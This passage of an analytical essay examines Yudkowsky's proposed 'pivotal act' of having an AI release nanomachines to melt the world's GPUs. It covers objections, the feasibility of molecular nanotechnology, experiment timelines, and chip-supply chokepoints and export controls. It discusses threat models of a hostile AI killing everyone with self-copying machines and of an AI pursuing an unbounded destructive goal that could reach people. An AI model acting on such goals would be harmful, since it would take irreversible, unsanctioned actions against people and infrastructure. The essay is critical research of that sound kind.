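Another objection in the thread was that people could do without GPUs. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in almost every computer, can perform the same calculations, but fewer at a time. The commenter recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which researchers had made a group of CPUs competitive with the GPUs of the day, but admitted that the researchers probably all worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. The paper is weak evidence about AI training today, but CPUs don't have to be nearly as good as GPUs for the objection to hold. If each CPU did a tenth of a GPU's work, ten times as many could replace the lost GPUs, at a much higher cost in electricity and networking. Better training methods would reduce the number needed.

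The same commenter described a curve that runs from destroying no computers, which wouldn't slow AGI development at all, to destroying all of them, which would stop it indefinitely. In between, destroying each additional kind of computer causes more delay and more disruption to everything else that depends on computers. Nobody in the thread showed that melting only GPUs would cause enough delay. Melting CPUs too would destroy the machines that run banks, telephone networks and power grids.

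The commenter also expected the chip industry to work out how the swarm distinguishes permitted CPUs from forbidden GPUs, and then perhaps to design an AI chip that the swarm would treat as permitted. A reader of another discussion bet that people would find ways around the swarm's definition of "GPU". To prevent this, the swarm might have to destroy many more kinds of chip from the beginning.

The work could also be spread across many places. The commenter who asked what a computer was also mentioned SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Yudkowsky's ban on more than one networked GPU seems to cover this, but it also covers much else, because any two computers on the internet are networked, including two phones with GPUs. To tell a video call from a distributed training run, the machines would have to inspect the data passing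 between computers, which people can encrypt. Slow connections make it hard to train a large model on scattered computers, but a rule that relies on this would need revising whenever researchers find a way to train with less communication.

The reply to the objections about CPUs and disguised chips was that whoever controlled the GPU-melting machines could also take any further steps needed to keep AGI stopped. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if an AI could safely send machines around the whole planet to find and melt GPU farms, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to do so.

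This answers the objection about power but makes the alignment problem worse. People can at least write down a fixed list of forbidden chips and check it in advance. Once designers begin to evade the list, somebody has to keep changing it, or the AI has to pursue the list's purpose directly and destroy whatever might help to train a dangerous AI. That purpose has no obvious limit and could include CPUs, chip factories or the people who write training software. The operators would be depending on the AI to understand that they didn't mean those people. One commenter said he was confused about why anybody would think such a task dramatically easier than the alignment problem itself. He thought it was so difficult because the machines had to be told to destroy some computers and spare others.

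### Sparing people, keeping watch and stopping

Machines in the open air would get into people's lungs, food and water. To avoid harming people, the AI would have to know how its machines behave inside humans, animals and plants. It would also have to know which devices keep people alive and what else depends on a given chip, since melting a processor in an operating theatre or a moving car could kill someone the machines never touched. Even machines that worked perfectly would cause economic losses. Sudden deaths would make some errors obvious, but a slow illness might take years to trace to the machines, which would have spread everywhere by then.

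After destroying the existing GPUs, the machines would have to keep watching for new ones. At the growth rate reported by You, chipmakers sold about 6 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, or almost 70,000 a day. In a day and a half they sold as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, so even a short lapse would matter if the factories survived and kept running. The machines would need to recognise chips that didn't exist when they were made, including chips designed to evade detection. If they missed some, nobody might notice until the chips had been used to train a powerful AI. If their criteria were too broad, they would destroy new equipment that had nothing to do with AI. It is also unclear how quickly people could rebuild the industry.

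Stopping the machines is difficult because there are so many. If one in a trillion of the 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> machines failed to receive or act on an order to stop, 150,000 would keep running, and each could make copies of itself. A safer design would have every machine shut itself down unless it regularly received a signal to continue. But then anyone who blocked the signal would end the ban.

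One reader of *AGI Ruin* pointed out that if the police arrested the team, nobody would be left to control the machines, which would either keep destroying GPUs indefinitely or run until a timer or other condition stopped them. Yudkowsky wanted somebody to be able to lift the ban, so the machines would need a way to identify whose order to accept, even after a fight over who owned the project. If they got this wrong, they might continue after a genuine order to stop or obey a forged one.

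### Why the open air is needlessly hard

Yudkowsky considers the example needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to search the open world. In the 2021 thread, he said they would have to travel safely across the Earth's surface, avoid bacteria, and survey the whole planet without harming people or vital infrastructure.

Developers could not properly test beforehand how often the machines would destroy the wrong chips. To be 95 per cent confident that the machines wrongly destroy fewer than one chip in a million, they would need about three million trials without an error, and the trials would have to resemble the places where the machines would go. A laboratory doesn't contain the world's old factories, home-made electronics and unusual medical implants, or engineers trying to fool the machines. The first realistic test would be the release itself, which operators might be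 unable to reverse.

In a later discussion, a commenter who defended pivotal acts described a much narrower task. The AI would think about physics within a small volume of space and design a few complicated machines there, without thinking about the rest of the world or trying to steer it. The commenter wrote that this might be astonishingly difficult and still be far easier than aligning an AI with unlimited scope. A critic didn't see how an AI could melt the GPUs without modelling humans, since governments would try to stop it. The commenter answered that the team could retreat somewhere out of reach, such as the Moon, or use fast emulations of human brains to do the necessary thinking about people.

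That might protect the team, but the machines in the air would still have to recognise a pacemaker and get past people hiding chips. This is why "needlessly" is the important word in Yudkowsky's complaint. An AI that builds something inside a sealed laboratory needs to know almost none of this, and if he is right that a smaller act would be enough, nobody has to solve the open-air problem.

Melting GPUs would be easier if the machines only had to work inside data centres whose locations are already known, rather than in the open world. But melting every chip at the 86 sites that Epoch AI has mapped would leave about 56 per cent of the world's AI compute. For the mid-2026 stock, that is roughly 17 million H100e, slightly more than chipmakers had sold in total by the autumn of 2025.

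## Is molecular nanotechnology possible, and could AI develop it quickly?

The machines in Yudkowsky's example would be built with molecular nanotechnology, which means making things by putting atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Nobody has made anything like them. Whether a pivotal act could use them depends on whether they are physically possible, whether anyone knows how to build them starting from today's tools, and how quickly an AI could do it. People arguing about nanotechnology often answer one of these questions when asked another, but someone can prove that a machine could exist without knowing how to build it, and past human failures don't establish what a far more capable AI could do.

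A bacterium consists of molecular machines and makes copies of itself from simple chemicals, so self-copying machines of that size can exist. The dispute is about whether molecular machines could do things bacteria can't: work in dry air or a vacuum, build with diamond or metal, and follow a program exactly.

### Drexler's factories

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by holding molecules in exactly the right place to react. In 1986 he named these machines "assemblers" and wrote that they would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", according to *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a summary from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis.

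The central idea of molecular nanotechnology is mechanosynthesis. A chemist normally mixes substances and lets the molecules collide at random, relying on the wanted reaction being more likely than the others. In mechanosynthesis, a machine carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place. The molecule touches nothing else on the way, which prevents most unwanted reactions. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that the machine can also supply energy by pushing or pulling, driving reactions that would not happen by themselves. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

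Small machines also work faster. An arm a million times shorter has a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many movements. A factory full of such arms would make a million times as much relative to its weight in the same time. If each factory could make the parts for another, the number of factories would keep doubling, which people in the field call exponential assembly.

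At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) sketched an intermediate system made of self-assembled devices about 100 nanometres across, with about 10<sup>15</sup> devices to a gram. He suggested, with a question mark, that they might produce their own weight in goods every day. This is at least consistent with his other figures. A device that size weighs about as much as 50 million carbon atoms, and at a thousand steps a second it takes 86 million steps a day, so each step would have to add only about one atom's weight. If the devices could also copy themselves, one device would become a gram after 50 daily doublings and a tonne after 20 more, but whether they could is the difficult question.

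Drexler's factories are also quite unlike the machines that would melt the GPUs. He wrote in 2003 that they would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and his 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix emphasised the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A factory might still produce a swarm. The 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> machines needed to cover the Earth's land would weigh about 150 grams if each were a tenth of a micrometre across, and about 150 tonnes at ten micrometres. Machines from a factory would not need to copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control. But they would still have to fly, find power and sense their surroundings, which an arm in a sealed factory does not have to do.

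### The quarrel over fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought assemblers were impossible. Putting every atom in its place, he wrote, "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised two problems, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because a finger that bonds to an atom may not release it.

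Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three more letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler said his assemblers did not have the fingers Smalley described. Enzymes and ribosomes, which cells use to make molecules, don't grip every atom separately either. The atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule.

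In response to the comparison with enzymes, Smalley wrote that enzymes need water and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper, so an assembler that relied on enzymes could not build most of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms take the place of the water and random motion in a cell, and that groups of atoms next to the reaction site can imitate the helpful effects of a solvent. If a reaction gives the wrong product, he argued, the designer can change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would produce some reaction, but usually not the one you wanted. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very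 short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley did not show that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. His argument was partly aimed at fingers that Drexler had not proposed, and it partly assumed that only something like an enzyme in a liquid can control a reaction precisely. His point that the list of workable reactions would be short is much stronger, because Drexler had only calculations to answer it with. Neither man could settle by argument how many reactions would work. Both also had concerns outside chemistry. Smalley feared that frightening stories about nanobots would reduce public support for the field, and Drexler feared that denying the danger would leave the United States unprepared.

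Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. A US law dated two days after the magazine's issue called for something close to one. The result was the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The law required a study of self-assembly, in which molecules form a structure by themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze. The committee found that manufacturers already used it for materials and simple devices, but explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough for complex machines because it cannot correct errors. If each part has a chance *p* of going wrong, a product with *n* parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one error per thousand parts, a thousand-part product is perfect 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-part product is perfect about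 once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee also considered Drexler's factories, and found them hard to assess because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas by experiment. His arguments used accepted science, but the tools he described could only be built with other tools that did not exist. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to then-current studies of space elevators. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would be available, how often they would fail, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. It recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, written for the RAND Corporation, Nelson and Shipbaugh had also judged the field too immature for a credible road map. The Foresight Institute, which was on Drexler's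 side, called the committee's report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

The physical question remains roughly at that point. The committee named no law of nature that such factories would break, but they may still be unworkable.

### The diamond programme

Researchers have been able to move single atoms since about 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface with an extremely fine tip that can also push atoms around. The xenon atoms were so weakly attached that the letters could survive only at very low temperatures. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Illinois used such a microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and Australian researchers later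 used the method to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. These experiments rearranged or altered a surface, whereas an assembler would have to build upwards from it.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines the most direct attempt to develop molecular nanotechnology. Titotal, a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale systems, wanted to know what lay behind Yudkowsky's suggestion that a hostile AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase, but diamondoid mechanosynthesis was a real research programme. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led it from the early 2000s as the Nanofactory Collaboration. They chose diamond for its stiffness and planned four stages: place carbon atoms mechanically, assemble complex molecules to order, run many tools in parallel, and build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three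 stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly all the work was theoretical. One paper simulated two designs for a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond and then withdraws. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall, and tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon tended to come away with the tool because that took less energy. The better design failed four times out of five, and the other failed every time. A later paper claimed that the better design succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The original paper also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, a serious problem for a factory meant to contain vast numbers of them.

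Only one experimental group joined, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had previously criticised the idea. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few poorly resolved images. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so whenever the tip lost its shape, the team had to take it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They then moved to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal considered the diamond programme "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if possible at all.

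Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on diamond. He apparently wrote in a reply that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. titotal objected that the new phrase adds nothing, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. titotal is right about the phrase, but the failure of one material is little evidence against the others. titotal agreed with this broader point, and put the chance that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are possible at above 95 per cent for some material and 10 per cent or less for diamond.

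Another commenter noted that machines made from materials softer than diamond might be possible but lack the precision that makes Drexler's factories attractive. Diamond's stiffness is supposed to let the machines make exact, repeatable movements. Softer machines would depend more on chance, as cells do, and would need other machines to repair and recycle them.

### Carbon on silicon

Research on diamondoid nanotechnology was more active than it appeared. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the website of a chemist in the field, says that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two prominent advocates of the technology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. An earlier post, Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), explains that during those years the researchers filed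 patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. Anyone who searched the journals would have concluded, as titotal did, that the work had stopped.

Since August 2025 the company has released a series of papers, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. Tall molecules stand on a surface, and a flat piece of silicon moves above them. Each molecule both images the silicon and acts as a tool that can add atoms to it or remove them, so the experimenters can inspect the silicon before and after each change. The molecules also have a known structure, whereas the tip of an ordinary microscope may change shape unnoticed.

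With this arrangement, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms on prepared sites at 4 degrees above absolute zero, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X and stacked one pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms. In 2023, titotal had described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard, which is still true on diamond but no longer on silicon.

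The same company has reported other reactions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a newsletter about cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), says that Barrera and colleagues removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. It also describes *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), in which Blue, Morin and colleagues redesigned a tool to remove silicon atoms and do nothing else. The tool did this in all 163 operations, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. In one case they found an unwanted atom left on the surface and removed it, a simple kind of error correction.

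According to the newsletter Biostasis, the results give Drexler substantial support against Smalley. Its readers have an interest in that conclusion because they are counting on nanotechnology to revive them, but it seems correct on the narrow point. The tools do release the carbon, and they do so without a finger on every atom. Smalley's list is now a little longer but still very short, and the evidence comes from one company's own papers, with no independent replication so far.

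This work is still very far from building a machine. To build two four-atom chains side by side, Cowie and colleagues need four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Operators can use the microscope to catch and correct mistakes, but doing so takes time. Even at one successful placement a minute, a single tool adding carbon in pairs would need nearly 50 years to assemble the 50 million atoms in one of Drexler's 100-nanometre devices. Building one faster would require running huge numbers of tools at once, and use alters the company's tools, so they have to be replaced or reloaded.

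### DNA and designed proteins

Another approach is to start from biology, which already has machines that build molecules in enormous numbers. In 2003 Drexler himself recommended using self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid, then using those to make better ones. Researchers can design strands of DNA that fold into cubes, spheres and flasks, and titotal reports that one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. The newsletter MNT Weekly Delta (2026) lists more recent progress, including rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and a computer method for designing structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

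AI has made the most difference with proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2025 Baker's laboratory published enzymes designed from scratch with AI tools. Designing an enzyme is harder than designing a protein with a fixed shape, because an enzyme has to work through several stages of a reaction. The laboratory still had to make and test many candidates to find good ones.

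Proteins are soft, and most of them need water, so Smalley's old objection applies to this progress. The National Research Council's committee thought the limit less strict than he did, since researchers had already adapted some proteins to conditions very unlike those in a living cell. In *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong thread on titotal's post, a commenter suggested cells that use materials such as carbon nanotubes, which only factories can now produce in quantity. Such a cell might do much more than a bacterium without being one of Drexler's machines. titotal doubted that biological machines would help to build dry ones, and asked how a protein robot would stop two tools from sticking together. Nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a machine that works without proteins.

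### Thinking and testing

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats detailed studies such as Drexler's as a lower bound. If human engineers can already describe machines that look physically attainable, a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well, perhaps by a method nobody has imagined. This is a reasonable argument about what can exist, for anyone who trusts the studies, but it doesn't set a limit on how long the work would take. A design for a finished factory leaves out the intermediate tools needed to build it, which the committee found missing.

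Yudkowsky's forecasts in this area have been poor. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he gave Drexler's rough figure as 2015. His forecasts suggest that he underestimated how hard it is to turn a design into a working machine, though they don't refute his view of superintelligence, since they were mainly about human research.

titotal expects experiments to hold an AI back. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so researchers use approximations, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why yesterday's attempt failed. An AI that hires people to do this will move at their pace, while one that wants to do without them must first have an automated laboratory, which people would also have to build.

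Several readers thought this missed the point. One wrote that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, and that human progress was irrelevant to that. He put the chance that they would produce some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be diamond at about 5 per cent, though he called both numbers wild guesses. He argued that in 1600 titotal would have called flying machines impossible or thousands of years away. titotal replied that a prediction in 1600 of at least a century would have been right, and that Earth might not have enough laboratories and computers to do the task in a single year, however many minds were available.

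To isolate what thought alone can do, another reader imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists with perfect memories, a billion years to think and a total computing budget of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, but no useful experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of success. Such a team could search all existing data for patterns that people had missed, look for designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, and over-engineer everything so that moderate errors in its calculations wouldn't matter. His opponent accepted that an AI might find much better approximations, but not that it could do so in one attempt without new experiments.

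The recent work on silicon partly supports both of them. When Cowie and colleagues pull the tool away, the bond between the tool and the carbon has to break before the bond between the carbon and the silicon. A calculation on simplified molecules puts the strength of the first bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the second at 5.139, so the bond that has to break is about 1 per cent stronger. In practice it nearly always breaks first, so someone who relied on that calculation might have rejected a tool that works. A fuller simulation does produce the right outcome, so better calculation can help, but only the experiment showed which calculation to believe. Simulations also disagreed in the diamond research, where one found that the better tool succeeded one time in five and another found that it succeeded five times out of five.

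AlphaFold is the usual counterexample, because predicting how proteins fold looked hopeless in general but turned out to be manageable in practice. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and no comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI might need less data than AlphaFold did, or it might start by running experiments to collect the data.

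### Two hundred experiments

How quickly AI could develop molecular nanotechnology depends heavily on the experiments required. Suppose, for illustration, that building the first working machine takes 200 week-long experiments, and that nobody can plan the next one before seeing the last result. If people need a week of thought after each result, the project takes 400 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly would still need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to run the experiments.

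| Assumption | Weeks | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A week of human thought after each experiment | 400 | 7.7 |
| Instant thought, everything in sequence | 200 | 3.8 |
| Half of the experiments can run ten at a time | 110 | 2.1 |
| The AI prepares for every possible result three rounds ahead | 67 | 1.3 |
| The AI predicts results, is right 90% of the time, and tests only every fifth step | 68 | 1.3 |
| Each experiment takes a day | 29 | 0.5 |
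| Simulation makes nine in ten experiments unnecessary | 20 | 0.4 |

Running experiments in parallel helps a great deal when they don't depend on one another. When they do, the AI can still run the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, it can complete three rounds in a week by running seven experiments at once: the first, two versions of the second, and four of the third. With ten possible outcomes, it would need 111. Completing ten rounds in a week would take 1,023 experiments, even with only two outcomes each. For mechanosynthesis, each experiment may require its own microscope, with a vacuum chamber and a supply of liquid helium, and building this equipment would take additional time.

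Simulation helps only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the AI predicts five steps, tests only the last, and has to repeat all five if any prediction was wrong. If each prediction is 90 per cent likely to be right, all five are right 59 per cent of the time, and the project takes about 68 weeks. At 70 per cent, all five are right only 17 per cent of the time, and the project takes about 238 weeks, which is longer than testing every step. The break-even point in this example is about 72 per cent. Combining improvements saves the most time. If simulation replaced nine experiments in ten and each remaining one took a day, the project would take 20 days. AI is already beginning to speed up the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can move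 individual molecules to build materials.

The same project could therefore take anywhere from a few weeks to several years, depending on the assumptions, and nobody knows which assumptions are right. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this complaint about the whole discussion. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. It sees much less support for the claim that very capable AIs would then quickly develop a particular machine, because almost nobody has worked out how hard that would be.

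Epoch AI suggests precisely defining a technology and specifying the AIs' abilities, number and equipment. The next step is to estimate the time or resources they would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Nobody has published a similar estimate for nanotechnology.

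Epoch AI also answers the complaint that nobody can model a superintelligence. It suggests starting with a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If they could build a nanofactory within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, people would at least know which extra abilities the argument depends on. This is a better use of a lower bound than Yudkowsky's because it considers how long the work would take. Epoch AI defends such exercises by citing Tsiolkovsky's sound rocket calculations, though it concedes that it selected successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's example also shows how long it can take to put sound calculations into practice, since 41 years passed between his paper and the first rocket in space.

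titotal was writing about a hostile AI that must work in secret. A developer planning a pivotal act might have willing staff, money and perhaps the help of a government, and could buy a thousand microscopes without hiding them from its own side. What it lacks is time. Yudkowsky gave the first developer between three months and two years before others catch up. To finish within that period, it would probably have to let the AI skip most of the tests and rely on predictions that no human could check, which requires both a more powerful AI and more trust in it. Testing every step would give people 200 chances to notice that something was wrong. But it would take 200 weeks, and by then the rival developers would have had AGI of their own for nearly two years.

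## Are chip factories and their suppliers a narrower target?

Stopping the production of AI chips would require no new invention, such as nanotechnology. Developers keep needing new chips, and far fewer companies make them than own them. A modern chip factory is too large and expensive to hide, whereas a swarm hunting GPUs would have to search every building on Earth. Several stages of production are also chokepoints that depend on very few firms or sites.

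The drawback of closing chip factories or their suppliers is that the effect is delayed, because existing lithography machines can keep printing chips and existing chips can keep training AI. Intervening further up the supply chain means dealing with fewer firms but waiting longer before any AI developer runs short of chips.

### From design to finished package

Production starts with a design. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips and over 66 per cent of their computing capacity by late 2025, while Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. Stopping production at the design stage would be hard because a designer can keep any number of copies of a design, and if one designer dropped out, the others could take over its orders at the factories.

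A factory needs an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which projects the pattern with light of very short wavelength, to print the finest features of a chip design on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. It delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until 2019. China has had strong reasons to develop its own advanced lithography since the United States began restricting its access to foreign equipment, but Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, doubts that the effort will succeed before 2030. If ASML lost a plant, it would presumably recover much faster than a newcomer could catch up, since it would still have its designs and most of its engineers. Meanwhile, chipmakers would keep using the machines they already own.

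The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Published market shares understate its position in AI because they cover chips of every kind:

- Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* gives TSMC 73 per cent of the business of making chips to other companies' designs, in both the first and the second quarter of 2026.
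- Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives it 70.4 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, with Samsung at 7.1 per cent and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 5.2 per cent.
- Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects only 44 per cent for 2026, because IDC's broader definition includes companies that make chips to their own designs.

SMIC has since come closer to second place, as TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports.

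A new factory takes years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. That took about four and a half years even though TSMC could draw on experienced engineers, working suppliers and its factories in Taiwan. After a disaster, governments might speed up permits, but every chipmaker would be ordering EUV machines from the same Dutch company.

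Intel and Samsung can also make very advanced chips. Both released products made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation of chipmaking, in early 2026. TSMC's first such product was still a few months away at the time of TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). If TSMC's factories disappeared, Intel and Samsung could take over some of its work sooner than anyone could build a new factory. They could not take over all of it, because the most advanced factories are already short of capacity and Samsung is still trying to raise the share of its 2-nanometre chips that work.

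An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In late 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the industry could make.

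China is also trying to replace these suppliers. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

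In the last stage, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a finely wired base. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for this, so it controls two stages in a row. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS, its main process for packaging AI chips, to 125,000 wafers a month.

Packaging may nevertheless be easier to replace than the other manufacturing stages. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips by 2028. Because SMIC cannot make transistors much denser, most of the gain would have to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Large packages fail more often, so Huawei may miss its goal. Still, it has a way to pursue better packaging, but no plan that would get it an EUV machine this decade.

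### Licences, limits and destruction

The states that host these companies can restrict them by law. A government can require a licence for every export and refuse licences for sales to some or all buyers. It can start by restricting exports to one country, then relax the rules if they do too much harm. Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop most of the world's AI chip production without help from an AI.

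This is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that he knew of no pivotal act people could carry out without superhuman AI. These governments already have the power to cut off nearly all new chips, so if the proposal fails, it must be because they won't use that power or because cutting off new chips isn't enough.

Governments could also agree to limit production, though no such agreement exists. Suppose they wanted to stop the world's stock of AI compute from growing. The stock in mid-2026 was about 31 million H100e, and Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. Replacing worn-out chips would then take between 5 and 10 million H100e a year in the long run. Chipmakers were selling at a rate of about 24 million a year in the second quarter of 2026, so they would have to cut production by roughly 55 to 80 per cent. In the first few years the limit would have to be lower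 still, because most chips are new and few will fail. The agreement would also have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, since each new generation does more work per chip.

Makers of phones, cars and games consoles would gain from such a limit. They buy memory from the same companies that make it for AI chips, and they paid more in 2025 because of demand from AI. The main difficulty is that China would have to join. A limit that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would leave SMIC and CXMT free to expand, and no government is likely to restrain its own industry for long while a rival's grows.

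The only advantage of destroying chip factories is that it does not require anyone's consent. It is much less selective than a licence, because the same factories make chips for phones and many other products. The target is also wider than "one company in Taiwan" suggests. Ending the production of advanced AI chips, and not just reducing it, would also require targeting Intel, Samsung and SMIC, as well as memory makers in at least three countries. Most of the engineers and designs would survive, and governments that had lost their chip supply would pay almost anything to restore it.

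### What export controls have achieved

The American export controls on China are the only large test of a lawful restriction. They began with chipmaking equipment and particular companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 the United States extended them to advanced AI chips in general, and it tightened the rules a year later.

Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's would provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even with the values most favourable to Huawei within the estimate's uncertainty, the figure is only 6 per cent. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

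The controls did not cause all of this gap, since Nvidia was well ahead before they began. Their effect is clearest in manufacturing. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC will fit about 224 million for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

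Huawei has also relied on foreign parts more than the controls were supposed to allow. When analysts took apart its leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, before the controls on memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Stockpiling before a restriction begins delays its effect, and a treaty would have the same weakness because companies would have reason to stock up while diplomats negotiated.

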